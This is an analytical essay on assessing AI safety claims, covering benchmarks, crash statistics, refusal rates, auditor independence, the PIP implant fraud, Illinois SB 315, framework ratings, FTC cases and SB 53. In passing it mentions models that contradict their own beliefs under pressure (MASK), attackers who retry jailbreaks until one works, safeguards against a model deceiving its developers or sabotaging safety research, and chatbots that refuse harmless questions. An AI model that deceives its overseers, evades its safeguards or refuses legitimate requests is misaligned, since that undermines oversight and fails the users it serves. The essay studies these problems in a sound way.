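If a model always reports the same confidence, its Brier score is the squared difference between its confidence and its accuracy, plus its accuracy times its error rate. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but reports 85% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. The second model is less well calibrated but gets a much better score because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score in language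 models, but only 0.20 between accuracy and calibration error alone.

To use the method on a new model, an assessor would estimate how much its safety score would rise from its extra capability alone. If earlier models gained three points on a safety benchmark for each point of capability, a new model that gained two points of capability would be expected to gain six points of safety. If it gained eight, only the other two would be evidence of safety work.

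However, a property can track capability and still matter for safety. A model that misreads fewer X-rays harms fewer patients, whether the improvement came from safety research or a larger training run. Ren and colleagues answer that researchers should work on something else if a problem will shrink anyway as models improve. That is good advice about where to spend effort, but it does not show that the harm stayed the same. The test is most useful for judging a safety claim when a company credits its safety programme with an improvement, or when it reports the properties that improve with capability and leaves out the ones that get worse.

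The correlations also cannot establish causation. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, in which case both scores would rise together. The figures cover models from 2024 and earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest, although anyone can repeat the method on newer models.

In 2025, Ren and other researchers followed their own advice with MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, separately from whether those beliefs are true. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. That same year, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16% of the studies behind them used statistical tests to compare models. Many small differences in safety scores may therefore be due to chance.

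### Safer than which drivers?

Comparisons with people have the same kind of problem, as Tesla's and Waymo's crash statistics show. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with its Autopilot driver-assistance system, against an American average of one every 702,000 miles, which made Autopilot look about nine times safer. In a study of 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, Waymo reported that its driverless taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, a nearly sevenfold reduction. The evidence for Waymo's figure is much better than for Tesla's, although the two look similar in size.

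| | Tesla's Autopilot figure | Waymo's study |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Largely motorways, compared with all American roads | City streets, compared with streets in the same cities |
| Driver | A human who supervises and can take over | No human driver |
| Crashes | Those that set off an airbag or similar restraint, compared with a national average whose threshold may differ | The same types of crash on both sides, such as those causing serious injury |
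| Data | Mainly quarterly totals | Methods and data on individual crashes |

Drivers mostly use Autopilot on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so it would look safer than average even if it made no difference. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, found that Teslas using Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes than Teslas using only other safety features. After he adjusted for motorway driving, the gap shrank to 10%. He could not compare Tesla's figures directly with the general public's because it was unclear how severe a crash had to be for Tesla to count it. Tesla owners also differ from the average driver in age and in the car they drive, and they may switch Autopilot off when driving gets difficult.

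In November 2025, Tesla published more detailed figures for its newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and defined what it counts as a major collision. Those figures still cover a human and a computer driving together, so they cannot show how safe the computer would be alone.

Waymo's study has limits too. Waymo employees wrote it, although a journal reviewed it. Serious crashes were so rare that the true reduction in them could be anywhere from 39% to 99%. A study that the insurer Swiss Re wrote with Waymo staff provides a partly independent check. It found that across 25.3 million miles, Waymo had about 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven cars with modern safety features, so the result does not depend on comparing new taxis with old cars.

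A good crash record also omits dangerous driving that doesn't lead to a crash. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Texas and Georgia. Nobody was hurt, so the problem did not appear in the injury statistics. That November Waymo also began carrying the public on motorways, which the study of 56.7 million miles had left out.

### A chatbot that refuses 99% of harmful requests

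Suppose a company announces, "Our chatbot refuses 99% of harmful requests." Its staff wrote 1,000 harmful prompts, and the chatbot refused 990 of them.

| Test | What the announcement leaves open | What the company could say instead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Whether a weapon recipe counts the same as a rude joke | Practical help with making a biological weapon |
| People exposed | Whom a bad answer could hurt | Anyone an attacker might target, including people who never use the chatbot |
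| System version | Which model, tools and filters the company tested | Version 4, with web search and the output filter on |
| Setting | Whether it covers long conversations or other languages | The public app, in English and Spanish, until the next model update |
| Risk accepted | Why 1% is acceptable | No more than one useful answer in 1,000 skilled attempts, a limit that outside biosecurity experts agreed |
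| Comparison | Whether 99% is an improvement | Version 3, and a person with an ordinary search engine |
| Evidence | Who wrote the prompts and how varied they were | 3,000 independent attempts by outside testers, with no useful answer |
| Harms not covered | Everything else | Self-harm, discrimination, and refusals of harmless questions |

Even the 99% figure is uncertain. With ten failures in 1,000 independent tests, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.7%, and it could be higher if many of the prompts were variations on a few ideas. Prompts that staff wrote for a test may also be easy for the chatbot to recognise, so the company should include attempts taken from real conversations.

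The average rate of harmful answers is a poor measure of the risk from a determined attacker, who can try again after each refusal. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. At the stricter limit of one in 1,000, the chance is still about 10%, so the company would also need to detect and block people who keep trying.

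A high refusal rate can also mean that a chatbot refuses harmless questions. One that refused every request would score 100% but be useless to a nurse asking about a dangerous dose. The company should therefore report how often version 4 refuses harmless questions, and whether its refusals improved more than its extra capability would predict. If the company cannot supply any of this evidence, it can still truthfully say that version 4 refused 990 of 1,000 prompts written by the company's staff.

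## Who checks safety claims, and what follows when they are false

When a company announces that its chatbot refused 990 of 1,000 harmful prompts, its own staff may be the only people who have read the answers. Everyone else has to trust the company or whoever checked its claim.

| Who checks | Who chooses the questions | Who gets access | Who sees the result | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
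| The developer | The developer | Its own staff | The developer, and the public if it publishes | The developer's managers |
| An auditor the developer hires | The two of them, within any legal minimum | The auditor, on terms the developer agrees to | The developer first; others may get a redacted copy | The developer, or a regulator if the developer broke a law |
| An auditor someone else assigns | The body that runs the scheme | The auditor, on the scheme's terms | That body and the developer | That body |
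| A public authority | Legislators and officials | Officials with legal powers | Officials, and the public if they publish | The authority, which may be able to fine the developer or block a release |

A developer's own staff know the model best and can test it long before an outsider could. OpenAI's own monitoring caught the network breach of September 2026. But a developer can keep an embarrassing result to itself, and outsiders won't know to ask about it.

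The White House has chosen to rely on auditors hired by the AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed its "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the commitment as self-regulatory. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, and have a committee of its own board evaluate the reports.

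The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027, so they will choose the auditors a month before the standards are due. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for completing an audit.

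An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to report favourable results. The best evidence comes from a pollution control experiment that Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a random selection of plants, the state regulator instead assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and technicians repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that had broken the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

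The experiment changed several things at once, so the way auditors were assigned may not explain the result on its own. Particulates also have an agreed unit and a legal limit, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of catastrophic risk. Still, paying auditors from a central fund and spot-checking their work would be cheap to copy.

Congress is considering stronger checks. A draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead rely on independent verification organisations, and much will depend on who picks them. Government evaluators would not need repeat business from the companies they test, and the SAFE AI Act draft would let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous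 model. But most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. Public authorities also have problems, as the EU's AI Office is short of staff and the White House keeps its testing framework secret.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants to roughly 300,000 women around the world. The implants carried the CE mark, which PIP obtained with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company acting as the notified body. For years, PIP filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel named in its documents. It got away with this as follows:

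1. TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's design file and its quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making implants and keeping records.
2. The documents named an approved gel, so they looked correct.
3. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit.
4. PIP's staff hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that he had ordered this.
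5. TÜV Rheinland never had an implant tested and never examined PIP's business records. A patient who later sued argued that invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

Surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, and in March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines agency found the industrial silicone. A British expert review concluded that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as others, but found no evidence of long-term toxic effects. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013.

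PIP had gone bankrupt, so patients sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to test devices, examine business records or arrive unannounced. It had to act only when it had evidence that something might be wrong. A certifier that inspects documents on announced visits is unlikely to find such evidence. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. By then, EU legislators had tightened the rules, and notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years and test samples.

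An AI developer's safety framework, committees and test reports resemble PIP's quality system, and the model customers use resembles the implant. An auditor who reads only the reports cannot tell whether customers are using the version the developer tested, or whether the tests were any good. PIP committed fraud, whereas an AI developer is more likely to update a model without repeating every test. Testing the model itself could catch either problem.

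The EU AI Act partly reflects this lesson. A notified body that is not satisfied with a provider's tests of a biometric system must carry out its own tests. Vendors of hiring software assess their own products, so the rule does not help rejected applicants.

### Illinois's audit clause

The table, based on the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly, describes the yearly audit that SB 315 requires of large frontier developers.

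| Subject | What the clause requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | An audit of compliance with section 10 of the law, which covers the framework, reports on new models and false statements | Incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are in other sections |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result | The developer picks the auditor and can pick another one next year |
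| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | Any mention of testing the model; the developer may also restrict note-taking and copying |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it | A right for state officials to see the full report |
| Start | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later | A deadline for the auditor to finish |

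Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the clause as a move from disclosure to "independent verification". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) calls it a "compliance audit", which is more precise because the auditor mainly verifies that the developer followed its own framework. Suppose a framework allows the release of any model that scores below 80% on 50 questions about biological weapons. The auditor can confirm that the developer asked 50 questions and that the model scored 72%. The audit does not cover whether 50 questions were enough or whether 80% was a sensible limit.

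Section 10 also contains the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so auditors have to consider it. If a developer told the public that a risk was negligible while its own tests suggested otherwise, the auditor should report a violation. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power. These provisions would let a determined auditor investigate thoroughly, but a lazy one could mark them as satisfied after a few interviews.

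Illinois's independence rules are much weaker than those for financial auditors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made lead partners rotate every five years and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Illinois requires no rotation and has no such board. A large consulting contract might count as a "financial interest", but the Illinois law does not define the term.

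Companies had some influence on the clause. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications and the content of audits responded to concerns from Anthropic and others, including Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, which campaigned for the law. Because the concerns came from such a mix of groups, the amendments are weak evidence of regulatory capture.

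The audit is narrow and will be only as strict as the framework, but it is still useful. Each year the Illinois attorney general will receive a signed report listing any material deviations from the law, while California's attorney general has to wait for a tip.

### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, rates how demanding 12 companies' frameworks are, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI published the supporting quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

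Of the 12 companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many companies wrote in their frameworks that they "may consider" important steps, such as pausing development, so outsiders could not predict what they would do.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found among its competitors on every criterion. The gap was widest for governance, where the best available practices would earn 75% and the median company scored 20%. Aviation had decades to develop its methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. But companies do not need new science to appoint a risk officer, so the field's immaturity is a poor excuse for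 low governance scores.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses affordance analysis, which identifies the actions an object or document makes possible. It sorts OpenAI's provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action, then compares the framework with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk. The framework requested evaluations in only three of its own priority areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It allowed OpenAI to evaluate unfair discrimination but did not request it. According to Coggins and colleagues, the framework demanded no evaluations.

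They reached that last conclusion partly by definition. They point out that the framework is only a PDF, but by that standard no company policy could demand anything. Since they wrote, SB 53 has also allowed California to fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. Their claim that the framework "encourages" the release of models with medium capability for severe harm is overstated. OpenAI had stopped using the "medium" category because it triggered no extra safeguards, so the framework permits these releases more than it encourages them.

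Coggins and colleagues make a much stronger point about who decides. The framework lets OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, reject the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group or decide without it. A chief executive who overrules the safety staff therefore hasn't broken the framework, so the state has no violation to punish under SB 53. They add that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-led the board committee that oversees these decisions, but this was out of date because he had left the committee in September 2024.

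The Future of Life Institute published the newest broad rating, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
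| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a replacement. Some companies said they would decide whether to pause based on what competitors did. That position is understandable for any one company, but no company would pause first if they all took it.

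The index is less neutral than it looks. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for regulation, and companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. A company could run excellent tests and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. The reviewers also chose their own weights and kept their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

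### Where the raters disagree

Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute assessed companies' frameworks under the same four headings, and both ranked Anthropic's first. But Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%, which would be a fail in most schools, while the institute gave it a respectable B-. Companies had updated several frameworks between the two assessments, but the standards also differed. Stelling and colleagues looked for specific commitments that are normal in other dangerous industries, whereas the institute's experts had more room for judgement. A company could truthfully quote either result, so readers need to know what full marks would have required.

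Other ratings use the word "safety" for something different. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced a "Safety Index" that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one that uses common tricks to get past refusals. A company could do well or badly on it regardless of whether it has published a framework or how good that framework is.

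Reading a company's published policy cannot show whether the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they assessed whether commitments existed, not how good they were. A company's conduct can be better or worse than its policy. Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2025 framework guaranteed no mitigation, yet the company paused training in September 2026, and the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment, partly because of its external testing. To judge a company's conduct, someone would need to know how many planned tests staff skipped, how often managers overruled staff and how long staff had before the release date. An auditor with access to internal records could find this out.

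### Advertisers need a reasonable basis

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive practices, and since the 1970s it has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. A company without one can break the law even if its claim turns out to be true. How much evidence a company needs depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do and the cost of gathering the evidence. If a company advertises that "tests show" something, it must have tests that show it.

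The FTC has applied this rule to several AI products:

- IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that it said had no gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company lacked the evidence. It had also claimed to train the software on millions of faces, when it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variations of them.
- Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text, hardly better than tossing a coin.
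- Evolv sold AI-powered scanners to schools as a way of keeping out weapons. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the scanners missed some weapons but flagged harmless items. In one case, a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another.

All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The Evolv case is the closest to a dispute about AI safety, because the schools were buying protection. The settlement let some of them cancel their contracts, but it came two years after the stabbing.

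The IntelliVision case matters more for structural harm. The company had made a specific claim about bias to its customers, and the FTC needed to show only that the company could not support it, not that anyone had suffered discrimination. This is much easier than proving discrimination from a single decision.

The rule has two large gaps. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, although a company that later violates a settlement order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The second gap is that the rule covers objective claims, while courts tend to dismiss vague boasts as "puffery". A vendor that says its software produces equal selection rates for men and women has to be able to prove it, but may not have to prove that the software is "responsible". Vendors can therefore lower their legal risk by making vaguer claims, although the FTC can also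 act on what a vague claim implies to an ordinary customer.

### SB 53's ban on false statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added an exemption late in the process for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Illinois copied the ban and the exemption.

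California's rule on statements about catastrophic risk is in one way weaker than the rule for advertising. The FTC can act because a company had no proper evidence for a claim, whereas California has to show that the statement was false or misleading, and a developer has a defence if it believed the statement on reasonable grounds. That defence is sensible for forecasts, since nobody can be certain what an advanced model will do, but it is harder to justify for statements about what the company itself did, such as whether it ran a test.

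The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the watchdog group the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have done so.

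OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had explained the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model. Its tests had found no long-range autonomy, but it said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect measures. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

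The good-faith exemption would probably help OpenAI against a charge of making a misleading statement, because it published its interpretation. But the exemption applies only to statements, and SB 53 separately penalises a large developer that fails to follow its framework. The Midas Project has a stronger case on that second charge. OpenAI wrote the rule, found it unclear and chose the reading that required less of it. SB 53 makes it easy to amend a framework openly, and OpenAI could have done so before the release.

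The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that it was legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework. Until a court decides, developers have an incentive to make vague promises that are difficult to break.

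### Could the law treat "safe" like "green"?

The EU has dealt with a similar problem in environmental advertising. A 2020 study for the European Commission found that 53% of the environmental claims it examined were vague, misleading or unfounded, and that 40% had no supporting evidence. Since 27 September 2026, the Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive has banned several practices outright, each of which has an obvious equivalent in AI.

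| Practice the EU bans | Equivalent in AI |
|---|---|
| Displaying a sustainability label that neither a public authority nor a certification scheme stands behind | A "trustworthy AI" badge that the vendor designed itself |
| Making a generic claim, such as "eco-friendly", without recognised excellent environmental performance | "Safe and responsible AI" |
| Making an environmental claim about a whole product when it is true of only one part | Calling a chatbot safe after testing it only for help with weapons and hacking |
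| Presenting something the law requires of all such products as a special feature | Advertising compliance with SB 53 as a sign of unusual care |

Copying the ban on claims about a whole product would do the most good. Such a rule would have made it harder for OpenAI to call GPT-4o safe "by design" when the headline scores did not cover emotional dependence. A company could still advertise its results, but would have to say what they covered.

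The ban on generic claims would be harder to transfer to AI. A washing powder company can point to the EU Ecolabel as proof of excellent performance, but AI has no equivalent that experts broadly accept. A similar rule would therefore effectively ban companies from calling any AI product "safe" without further detail. Customers would lose little, since they learn very little from the word. The bigger risk is that companies would publish less about safety, as some have done with their environmental work for fear of being accused of greenwashing. Legislators could reduce this risk by exempting detailed technical reports and applying the rule only to marketing.

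Under the EU directive, the monitor behind a sustainability label must be competent and independent of both the trader and the scheme's owner. A similar rule for AI labels would help against badges that vendors award themselves, but it would not have stopped PIP. TÜV Rheinland was a separate company with long experience, and PIP's implants were still dangerous. An AI label would also need rules on what the certifier has to test.

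Such rules suit advertising better than political debate. In the United States, the First Amendment gives more protection to an executive's opinion about the future of AI than to a product advertisement. Officials could also use a law against mistaken forecasts to punish a researcher who warned of a danger that never appeared.

These laws may also do little for people rejected by hiring software. The EU's rules cover sales to consumers, so they would not apply to a vendor selling the software to employers. The FTC can act on claims made to businesses, as it did against IntelliVision, but a rejected applicant usually never saw the advertisement, and a settlement over it does not reopen the application. A vendor can also avoid making a false claim by saying nothing about bias, and the applicant then has to rely on discrimination law.
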